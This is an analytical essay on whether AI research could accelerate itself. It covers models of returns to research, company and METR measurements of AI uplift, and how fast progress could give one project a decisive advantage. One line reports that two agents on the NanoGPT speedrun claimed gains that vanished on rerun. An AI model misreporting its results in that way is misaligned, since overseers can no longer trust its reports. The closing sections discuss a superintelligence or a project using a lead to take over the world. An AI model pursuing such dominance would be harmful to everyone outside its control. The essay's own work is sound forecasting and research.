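The same problem arises with research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. In his model, AI must become able to do a growing share of the tasks and must also do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If AI never learns the remaining tasks, the people who do them slow the research. If AI learns the tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

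Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each kind of improvement, and both rates must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. From recent data, he estimates 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around both. The acceleration sustains itself in 49 per cent of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the true odds could be lower if compute for either is scarce.

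Under his formula, research output can still rise a great deal when automation is incomplete. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks, the earlier tenfold limit on output applies only if the tasks can't substitute for each other at all. With the partial substitution he assumes (σ = 0.61), the limit is about 370-fold. If AI does half the tasks, the limit is only about sixfold. So research is most likely to stall at a moderate level if AI remains unable to do a large part of it.

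### Narrow skills, broad skills and data

AI research could keep accelerating while AI remains only moderately capable at most other things, because the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help with AI research. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, broad capability accelerates only if its gains from better algorithms don't shrink too quickly.

Suppose efficiency grows by 50 per cent in one year, 100 per cent in the next and 200 per cent in the year after. If each one per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.4 per cent to broad capability in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third, broad capability grows by roughly 20 per cent every year. A hospital or a building firm would therefore see steady improvement even as the laboratory's efficiency growth accelerated sharply.

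Data is the most likely reason for such a split. AI learned largely from internet text and from examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, a model can get round this by making many attempts and learning from the ones that a computer confirms are successful. AI research is partly like this, because an agent can try a change and measure the result, but in biology it may take a slow and expensive experiment to find out whether an attempt worked.

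A laboratory cut off from such feedback could also misjudge its AI's progress. If it trains the AI to score well on tests that measure only part of what people want, the scores can keep rising after the AI has stopped becoming more useful.

Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of internet text is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help build new practice environments with automatic scoring, which would loosen the limit on data. Some researchers argue that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case the supply of data would matter less.

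Narrow progress might also turn into broad progress. An AI that was only good at optimising algorithms could discover a method for learning new skills from few examples, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility but consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration would leave AI far beyond human ability in some fields and below it in others, so whether capability had stopped at a moderate level would depend on the field measured.

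### A runway of limited length

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these effects in one model. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it means the average number of people each patient infects. For AI research the number is

gain × share that gets through ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

The gain is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The share that gets through accounts for improvements that never reach the next model, for example because nobody has time to test them. The feedback grows if the resulting number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1, as with the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile. This number expresses much the same balance as the one between λ and β, except that all three quantities here can change during the acceleration.

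Burtsev assumes that current methods can take AI only as far as some frontier, and that progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches it. The reproduction number must therefore fall below 1 before AI reaches the frontier. The runway is the stretch over which the number stays above 1.

His scenarios use a scale with present AI at 0, human-level AI at 0.5, far-superhuman AI at 0.8, and the frontier at 1. He sets the speed of research so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with some expert surveys, and assumes each improvement takes half a year to have an effect. Only the gain varies between scenarios. The last column of the table follows from his formula.

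| Gain | Years from 2026 to human level | Years from human level to far-superhuman | Level at which the reproduction number falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | never above 1 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 | never above 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

In the row for a gain of 3, self-amplification ends well before AI reaches human level, but AI still reaches that level eleven years earlier than it would without feedback. An acceleration that stops partway can therefore still leave a large permanent lead.

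The intervals change gradually across the rows instead of splitting into very long and very short ones. Interpolating roughly between the rows, I estimate that any gain from a little over 3 to about 10 gives an interval of one to ten years. That threefold range is wide enough that a gain within it would be no great coincidence. But these results don't show how likely any interval is. Burtsev calls the parameters illustrative, and he chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured the gain, the share that gets through or the rate of hardening.

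The model is even less informative about whether progress would stop at a moderate level. Both human-level and far-superhuman AI lie below the frontier by assumption, so every scenario reaches both, including the one with no feedback. If human level were at 1.1 on the same scale, beyond the frontier, no scenario would reach it, however strong the feedback. Burtsev adds that new methods could move the frontier outwards, and progress might then come in several spurts with slow periods between them.

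If laboratories learn from each other, they can accelerate as a group even if none would alone, just as software and chip research can together. Infrastructure can slow an acceleration by limiting which models a company can run. Its effect on the scenario depends on how much compute is available when software first makes human-level AI possible. If there is eight times as much as human-level AI needs, the limit has no effect. If there is twice as much, a shortage makes the progress from human-level to far-superhuman AI take longer. If there is three quarters as much, human-level AI itself arrives late.

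### Is there anything special about human level?

For the second sense of "intermediate", the main question is where the frontier lies. People who expect an explosion usually say that human level is an arbitrary place to stop. David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that physics and the theory of computation may well limit intelligence, but it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought one species close to the limit. Yudkowsky has long held that the whole human range, from the least able adult to Einstein, is only a small part of the scale of possible minds.

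Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the physical limits of brains and computers. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps in that time. Signals travel at about 120 metres a second or less in the brain, but can approach the speed of light in a computer. The skull also limits the brain's size. Bostrom thought humans might be close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation, because such a civilisation would begin to appear as soon as a species evolved that was just intelligent enough to build one.

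These arguments make a physical ceiling at human level look very unlikely, but a particular method could still have a lower ceiling. A larger language model might not reach human intelligence, even though the brain proves that matter can support it.

Human level is also special for current AI in one respect, because people supplied much of the training material and often judge the results. A system that learns by imitating experts has nobody better to imitate once it equals the best of them. This need not be a barrier, since chess programs passed the world champion and kept improving without an apparent pause, but a chess program's results can be scored from the rules alone. The argument that AI will pass straight through human level is therefore strongest for tasks that can be scored automatically and weaker for tasks where human judgement is the only standard.

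### How far a software acceleration might go

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a software explosion starting with a GPT-6-generation model could increase efficiency up to 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings. It also says that diminishing returns could end the explosion before it reached that limit.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They hold compute constant and assume that software progress depends on both AI labour and a fixed supply of experiments. The main uncertainties are how much automation speeds up research at first, how fast returns diminish and how far away the limits of software progress are. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year,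 and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast gives moderate outcomes substantial probability. It puts about a 40 per cent chance on three to ten years of progress being compressed into a shorter period, and another 40 per cent on a smaller compression or none. They present it as falling between the views of people who dismiss an explosion and people who expect a vast one.

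They measure progress in years at the recent pace, with compute and software both improving, and they credit software with half of it. Three years of progress from software alone would therefore take about six years' worth of software improvement. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency since GPT-2, that is about a 240-fold rise. Ten years of progress would take twenty years' worth, a 90-million-fold rise, so "intermediate" can cover a very wide range of outcomes.

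The simulation also starts with AI that can already do all AI research. If the acceleration stopped after a modest gain, AI would still match or exceed human experts in at least that field. The estimate is therefore better evidence for a moderate acceleration than for a moderate level of capability.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He first argues that such fast and prolonged growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence. This is a fair objection to anyone who is confident of an explosion, but a weaker one to a forecast like Davidson and Houlden's, which gives the extreme case a one-in-five chance. Someone who predicts that AI will stop near its present level also needs evidence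 for that level.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that increase is just over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades. Each doubling of effort therefore brought nearly five doublings of density, far above the threshold of r = 1. Returns in many other fields have been much lower, so the chip example doesn't show that AI research would accelerate.

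Thorstad also argues that progress slows to the pace of whatever is hardest to improve. Scarce experiments and tasks that AI can't do raise the same concern, and the reply depends on how strong the bottleneck is. In the experiment model, the bottleneck limits progress almost at once if σ is 0.5, but only after a 500-fold gain in research effort if σ is 0.9. Thorstad is right that defenders of the explosion haven't shown the bottlenecks to be weak, but existing estimates don't show that they are strong.

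Physical limits on chips guarantee that growth ends at some point. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and computers need energy and give off heat. These limits have much less bearing on when growth ends, because better algorithms can raise capability on existing chips, and the physical limits on what algorithms can achieve with those chips may be far away.

Thorstad's last reason is probably the hardest to answer. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, a thousandfold rise in efficiency might make AI only somewhat better. One reply is that these measures are partly conventional; chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale. The loop depends on how much more research a better AI gets done. If a small gain in ability lets an AI solve problems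 that no number of weaker copies could solve, modest gains on a test could still sustain an acceleration. Otherwise, the loop could fade at a moderate level, as in Yudkowsky's own example of an intelligence fizzle. There is very little evidence on how ability converts into research output.

Thorstad's arguments make it likely that any acceleration eventually ends, and most defenders of an explosion already accept that. One would also need a number to conclude that it ends early, such as a low σ or a large share of research that AI can't do. An acceleration that stalled early for lack of chips could resume as new ones arrived, unless the experiments it needed had grown just as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly elevenfold in two years.

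## What measurements of AI research show so far

The returns to research, r, mostly determine whether research would accelerate if AI did all of it, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. People still do much of the work, and a rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to produce this acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

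### Returns to research in software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare several ways of estimating r from the history of a field. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, but this works only when both have been growing steadily for a long time. They therefore also fit Jones's equation to the whole record with statistical models that allow for luck. Allowing for luck matters with a record like that of the chess program Stockfish, which improved gradually between 2013 and 2024 except for a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A method that assumes smooth progress can give too much weight to one such jump.

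Forethought reports central estimates of r that Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and colleagues worked, obtained for five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning with limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning video games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving large logic puzzles | 3.5 |

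Forethought gives image recognition the most weight because that field is closest to current AI. Epoch's estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1.

Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm in one large study became about 28 per cent more efficient each year on big problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns readers not to put much trust in this figure. Another reason for caution is that nearly half the algorithms in the study hardly improved, so the median sits just above a large group whose r would be near zero.

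Forethought thinks these estimates of r could be up to twice as high once they include improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model. Including new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, could plausibly double r again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and a software-only acceleration would happen with a fixed number. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

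The speed of progress varies widely across the final range. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed chips, λ is 0.6, and efficiency initially doubles once a year. Ten doublings would take about 150 years if r is 0.5 and about four years if r is 2.

Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as research effort. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field, the smaller group grows much faster because it starts with almost nobody, which lowers the estimate of r. Counting only people raises the estimate if compute for experiments is growing quickly, because progress made possible by the extra compute is attributed to the researchers.

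The data often can't show which measure of research effort is right. Erdil and colleagues say that in many cases no measure fits the record significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. This makes it harder to use the same record to predict what millions of AI researchers would achieve. Economists have had a similar problem in other fields. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but gave up because they couldn't count everyone whose work had made light cheaper, from the designers of generators to the discoverers of LEDs.

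### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI, used alongside people, already strengthens research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Elasticities compare percentage changes, but the index is in points, so they treat each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability and express the response of research effort as a percentage per point.

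1. *Returns to research.* One estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. The staff of leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown roughly threefold a year too, so r is about 1.
2. *Capability and efficiency.* Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, which is 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
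3. *The threshold.* If x is the response of research effort to one more point, the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed 0.154.

To reach the threshold, one more point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

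Nobody has measured the effect of that switch, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its tool for delegating programming to the model. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by 16 gives 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point.

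Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives 0.56, so on these figures the loop has a little over half the strength required. For comparison, a gain of 15 per cent a point over the same 16 points would have made research nearly twelve times as productive.

Feedback at 0.56 of the required strength already has a large effect. If β is 0.5 and the supply of staff and chips stops growing, then without help from AI each doubling of efficiency would take about 41 per cent longer than the one before. With this feedback, each would take about 16 per cent longer.

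### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic describes a March 2026 poll in which the median of 130 research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. That estimate is probably too high. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

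The fourfold figure also describes people's work, while the calculation needs the effect on research as a whole, including experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. As a rough calculation, if labour is a third of research effort and moderately easy to exchange for experiments (σ = 1), quadrupling it raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is about 3 per cent per point, a fifth of the threshold.

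The comparison is also mismatched, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. The gain per point is below 9 per cent if Mythos Preview scores higher on the index than Opus 4.8, and above 9 per cent if it scores lower.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and each estimate gives a different threshold if their other numbers stay fixed.

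| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all methods | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all methods | 2.1 | 7% |

Anson Ho of Epoch published the tenfold estimate in February 2026. Using it lowers the threshold below 9 per cent and reverses the conclusion. The corrected figure of 3 per cent stays below the threshold in every row. The finding that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends less on the choice of r than on how much weight one gives the point about labour's share.

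The strongest reason to doubt that conclusion is that 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has almost certainly risen along the way. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, for example, productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain would have risen from 6 per cent a point to 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published data that would distinguish this pattern from a steady 9 per cent.

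Spending inside the laboratories is changing quickly enough to make such a rise believable. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't say how large the share had become, and the share could still be small if it started from a tiny base. The report also makes r harder to estimate, because if this compute counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. The estimate of r would then be lower unless algorithmic progress had sped up too.

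In a note on the paper, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, two of its authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They mainly lack data that the companies already have, such as their spending on running AI for research. A trial that gave some researchers a newer model than others would measure the missing response directly. Its results would apply only to the present level of AI, though, because, as Ord showed, measurements over a limited range can't settle what happens beyond it.

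### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies on what its models contribute to AI research. All of it is self-reported, and in some of the tests Claude also did the grading.

Some figures measure how much work gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to their quality. It also says human code review has become a new bottleneck, as one would expect if AI speeds up some parts of research and leaves others to people.

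Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Comparing the models is informative because they all get the same task. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against assuming that real training would speed up by the same amount.

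Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's answer with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent.

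Anthropic already knew that the person had chosen badly at these moments. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If 64 and 20 per cent are typical rates, the model would make the better choice more often than the researcher only if researchers chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. Anthropic does not say how often they do. The improvement over time is evidence of better judgement, but the test doesn't show that Claude could direct research as well as the people it was compared with.

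The most striking result comes from a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress by the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents proposed and ran their own experiments and closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, the two researchers would have cost about $12,000, so the two budgets were comparable. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

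Every test on which Claude clearly surpasses people is scored automatically and has a goal set by someone else. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in the reports companies publish with new models. AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often fails at complicated debugging. According to METR (2026), only 4 of 18 respondents to a survey of Anthropic staff thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three more months of work on its scaffold.

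### Agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

The program in Anthropic's speed test had plenty of room for improvement, whereas experts have usually worked for years on programs at the frontier of AI research. So METR looked for a task that people had already optimised heavily. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) had earlier recommended such contests because they let researchers compare what agents contribute with what people have achieved over time. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026, through 82 successive records.

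METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. An agent's budget includes the cost of running it and of the chips it uses for experiments.

To use the measure, METR first had to estimate the labour cost of improvements made by people. It interviewed two of the most active contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent gain. It also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent because the model's figures for the six records from the interviews were too low. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent of improvement. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, and the labour for the whole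 contest up to April 2026 would have cost about $250,000.

METR then let six AI models work alone, starting from record 78 (85.56 seconds), with modest results. Each model had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

- GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing. They reported progress, but it disappeared when METR ran their programs again, because they had mistaken lucky runs for real improvements.
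- GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1 per cent, which gives an expenditure horizon of $2,300.
- Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent, with a horizon of $3,300.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two better models' ideas, but those ideas produced only 50 to 60 per cent of the speedup. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one". Most of the rest of the speedup came from adjusting settings, and some came from changes that would have worked only in this contest, such as stopping the training of one part of the network just before the finish.

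The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1 per cent improvement costs when people make it. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The gain itself, 1.5 per cent at best, doesn't depend on that estimate. It is as large as one or two ordinary human contributions, and people had made dozens in the contest.

METR explains the plateau by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. The agent picks those apples quickly and cheaply, and then more time doesn't help. A second run of the same agent gains little because the first has already taken what it could reach. An agent can therefore be better value than a person for the first $1,000 and worse for the next $10,000. The analogy also suggests that METR's result is somewhat too low, because record 78 already included work by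 agents.

There are other reasons the study may understate what AI contributes. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the agents' spending went on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, although METR doubts that a thriftier setup would have led to much larger gains. The agents also worked alone, whereas most AI research combines people and AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the study left out newer models such as Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. However, METR can't tell whether the companies trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

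Anthropic's employees could therefore be right that AI makes them several times as productive, even though agents working alone achieve little on well-optimised code. But for software progress to accelerate without people, agents would have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone. METR points out that if agents' returns no longer fell off faster than people's, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. It adds that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

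### What the speedrun implies about returns

The human half of the speedrun is also evidence about how fast ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5, the labour needed for a 1 per cent improvement hardly changed. METR infers that β is close to 0 over this range. If that held for AI research in general, and AI did all the work, λ would easily exceed β and research would accelerate strongly.

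METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and a single doubling of speed is too small a range to measure β well. If β were 0.2, a 1 per cent improvement would take only about 15 per cent more hours after that doubling, far too small a rise to detect when the hours are estimated from memory and guesswork.

The same data can also produce a low r. Between record 19 and record 82, training became about 2.3 times as fast while cumulative spending on labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000. That is 1.2 doublings of speed for 2.3 doublings of effort, which gives an r of about 0.5. But the count of effort starts in May 2024 and leaves out earlier research on training language models. If the contestants drew on earlier research worth $1 million, total effort rose only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, and r is nearly 5. Estimates for whole fields have the same weakness, though a longer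 record makes the starting point matter less.

### Has progress itself sped up?

If the feedback is strong, faster research should eventually make the models improve faster. Anthropic reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, used to double every seven months and has lately doubled about every four.

The three examples that Anthropic gives are less clear. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about 4 minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about 90 minutes, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours. Task length doubled four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Estimates for single models are too rough to show a slowdown, but these examples do not show progress getting faster between 2024 and 2026, when AI took over most of Anthropic's programming.

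A faster trend would not prove that the feedback caused it either. Staff numbers, chips and training compute were all growing several-fold a year, and that growth alone can raise the pace. METR adds that such results arrive late, because a better research process becomes visible only once the model it produced is finished. An acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 might not show up in any public measurement for months.

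### Forecasts of an acceleration

The measurements leave so much open that the way forecasters spread their probabilities matters. If the narrow-window argument is right, they should put most of the probability on either progress near its present pace or a very large acceleration, and little on anything in between.

In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Effective compute was rising 12- to 15-fold a year, with efficiency tripling and training compute growing four- or fivefold. Even a threefold speed-up would therefore fit three years of such growth into one, a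 rise of roughly 1,700- to 3,400-fold.

Each figure is the probability of exceeding a single level of acceleration, so neither shows whether the forecasters' expectations had one peak or two. The 8 per cent could be the upper tail of a distribution with one peak at no acceleration. It could also come mostly from a small second peak far above threefold, in which case the same people might have given 7 per cent to a thirtyfold acceleration. Asking them about several levels would have distinguished these possibilities.

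Davidson and Houlden's forecast for Forethought is more useful here because it divides the outcomes into three ranges. It gives about a 40 per cent chance that less than three years of progress will be compressed into one, a 40 per cent chance of three to ten years, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. With no dip in the middle, the distribution appears to have one broad peak, though finer divisions might show something else.

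Suppose r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, so that it is as likely to be below 1 as above it. If λ is 0.6 and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of progress changes by less than a factor of two over ten doublings when r is between 0.86 and 1.2.

| Value of r | What happens over ten doublings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.86 | pace falls by more than half | 39% |
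| 0.86 to 1.2 | pace stays within a factor of two | 24% |
| 1.2 to 2 | pace more than doubles | 37% |

The steady result is the least likely of the three, consistent with the narrow-window argument, but a one in four chance is not small. Forethought chose the range behind this probability largely by judgement, and better data could change the probability completely. If researchers established that r was between 0.9 and 1.1, a fairly steady pace would become the expected result in this model. If they established that r was above 1.5, a steady pace would no longer be a possible result.

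## From fast AI progress to extreme results for the world

If AI research crosses the threshold and algorithmic efficiency rises a thousandfold in a year, that alone is no reason to expect a thousandfold change in medicine, warfare or government. A forecast of extreme results for the world also requires premises about how AI capability turns into power, who ends up with that power, and whether people can still correct mistakes.

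Many researchers find it plausible that faster AI progress would speed up technology in general. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53 per cent gave at least even odds that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But technology could advance ten times faster without concentrating power. Four arguments link this speed to extreme results: a small lead could become decisive, society could lose the time it needs to adapt, a flaw in one AI system could pass to its successors, and early arrangements could become permanent.

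### The arithmetic of leads

If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead of a rival is 2^(L/D) times as capable. Faster progress therefore turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A six-month lead makes a project 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind | Over a rival one month behind |
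|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 2-fold |
| half a month | 4,096-fold | 4-fold |

If capability here means algorithmic efficiency, a 64-fold advantage lets the leader run 64 times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for an online reading group, explains why Bostrom took the possibility seriously. Leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates, a second project can begin its takeoff before the first finishes and still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence.

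A project with such an advantage could use it to create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to states to international bodies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to states. No authority currently stands above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. A state with a decisive advantage could replace this with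 hierarchy.

A project with a large lead might not use it to take over, though. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Readers in Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people avoid gambles that could destroy them.

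### Many competing projects

Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead, because projects buy most of what they need from each other, and useful ideas spread through trade, imitation and staff who change jobs. A project that kept everything secret would miss out on other people's improvements. Hanson warned in 2008 that expecting a winner-takes-all contest can start one, since a side that expects total defeat has little reason to cooperate. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals into pre-emptive action. The belief that a lead would be decisive could therefore cause a disaster even if it were false.

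Paul Christiano, who expects continuous progress, estimated in a contribution to Grace's post that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that a team wouldn't need to match the whole world's output if it could steal, or overpower a few armies. But Christiano thought governments would probably seize the assets of an economically dominant company before the company could seize theirs.

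Companies now have larger budgets, so the required factor is smaller, roughly a hundred for a company that spends $100 billion a year. To be a hundred times as capable as a rival six months behind it, the company would have to double its capability about every 27 days. Christiano accepted, however, that a sudden change in which resources matter could have the same effect. If AI research capacity became the most valuable thing in the world before anybody expected it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

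In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a decisive lead is possible without a sudden jump. He summarises the opposing view as a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, in which growth is spread over many projects, technology passes between them by trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. In the AI Impacts version of the essay, he grants that no nation gained a decisive advantage during the Industrial Revolution, because a few leading nations always kept each other in check. When people object that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, he answers that a superintelligence could do that. This is a good answer if only one project has a superintelligence, but Hanson and Christiano expect the others to be close behind.

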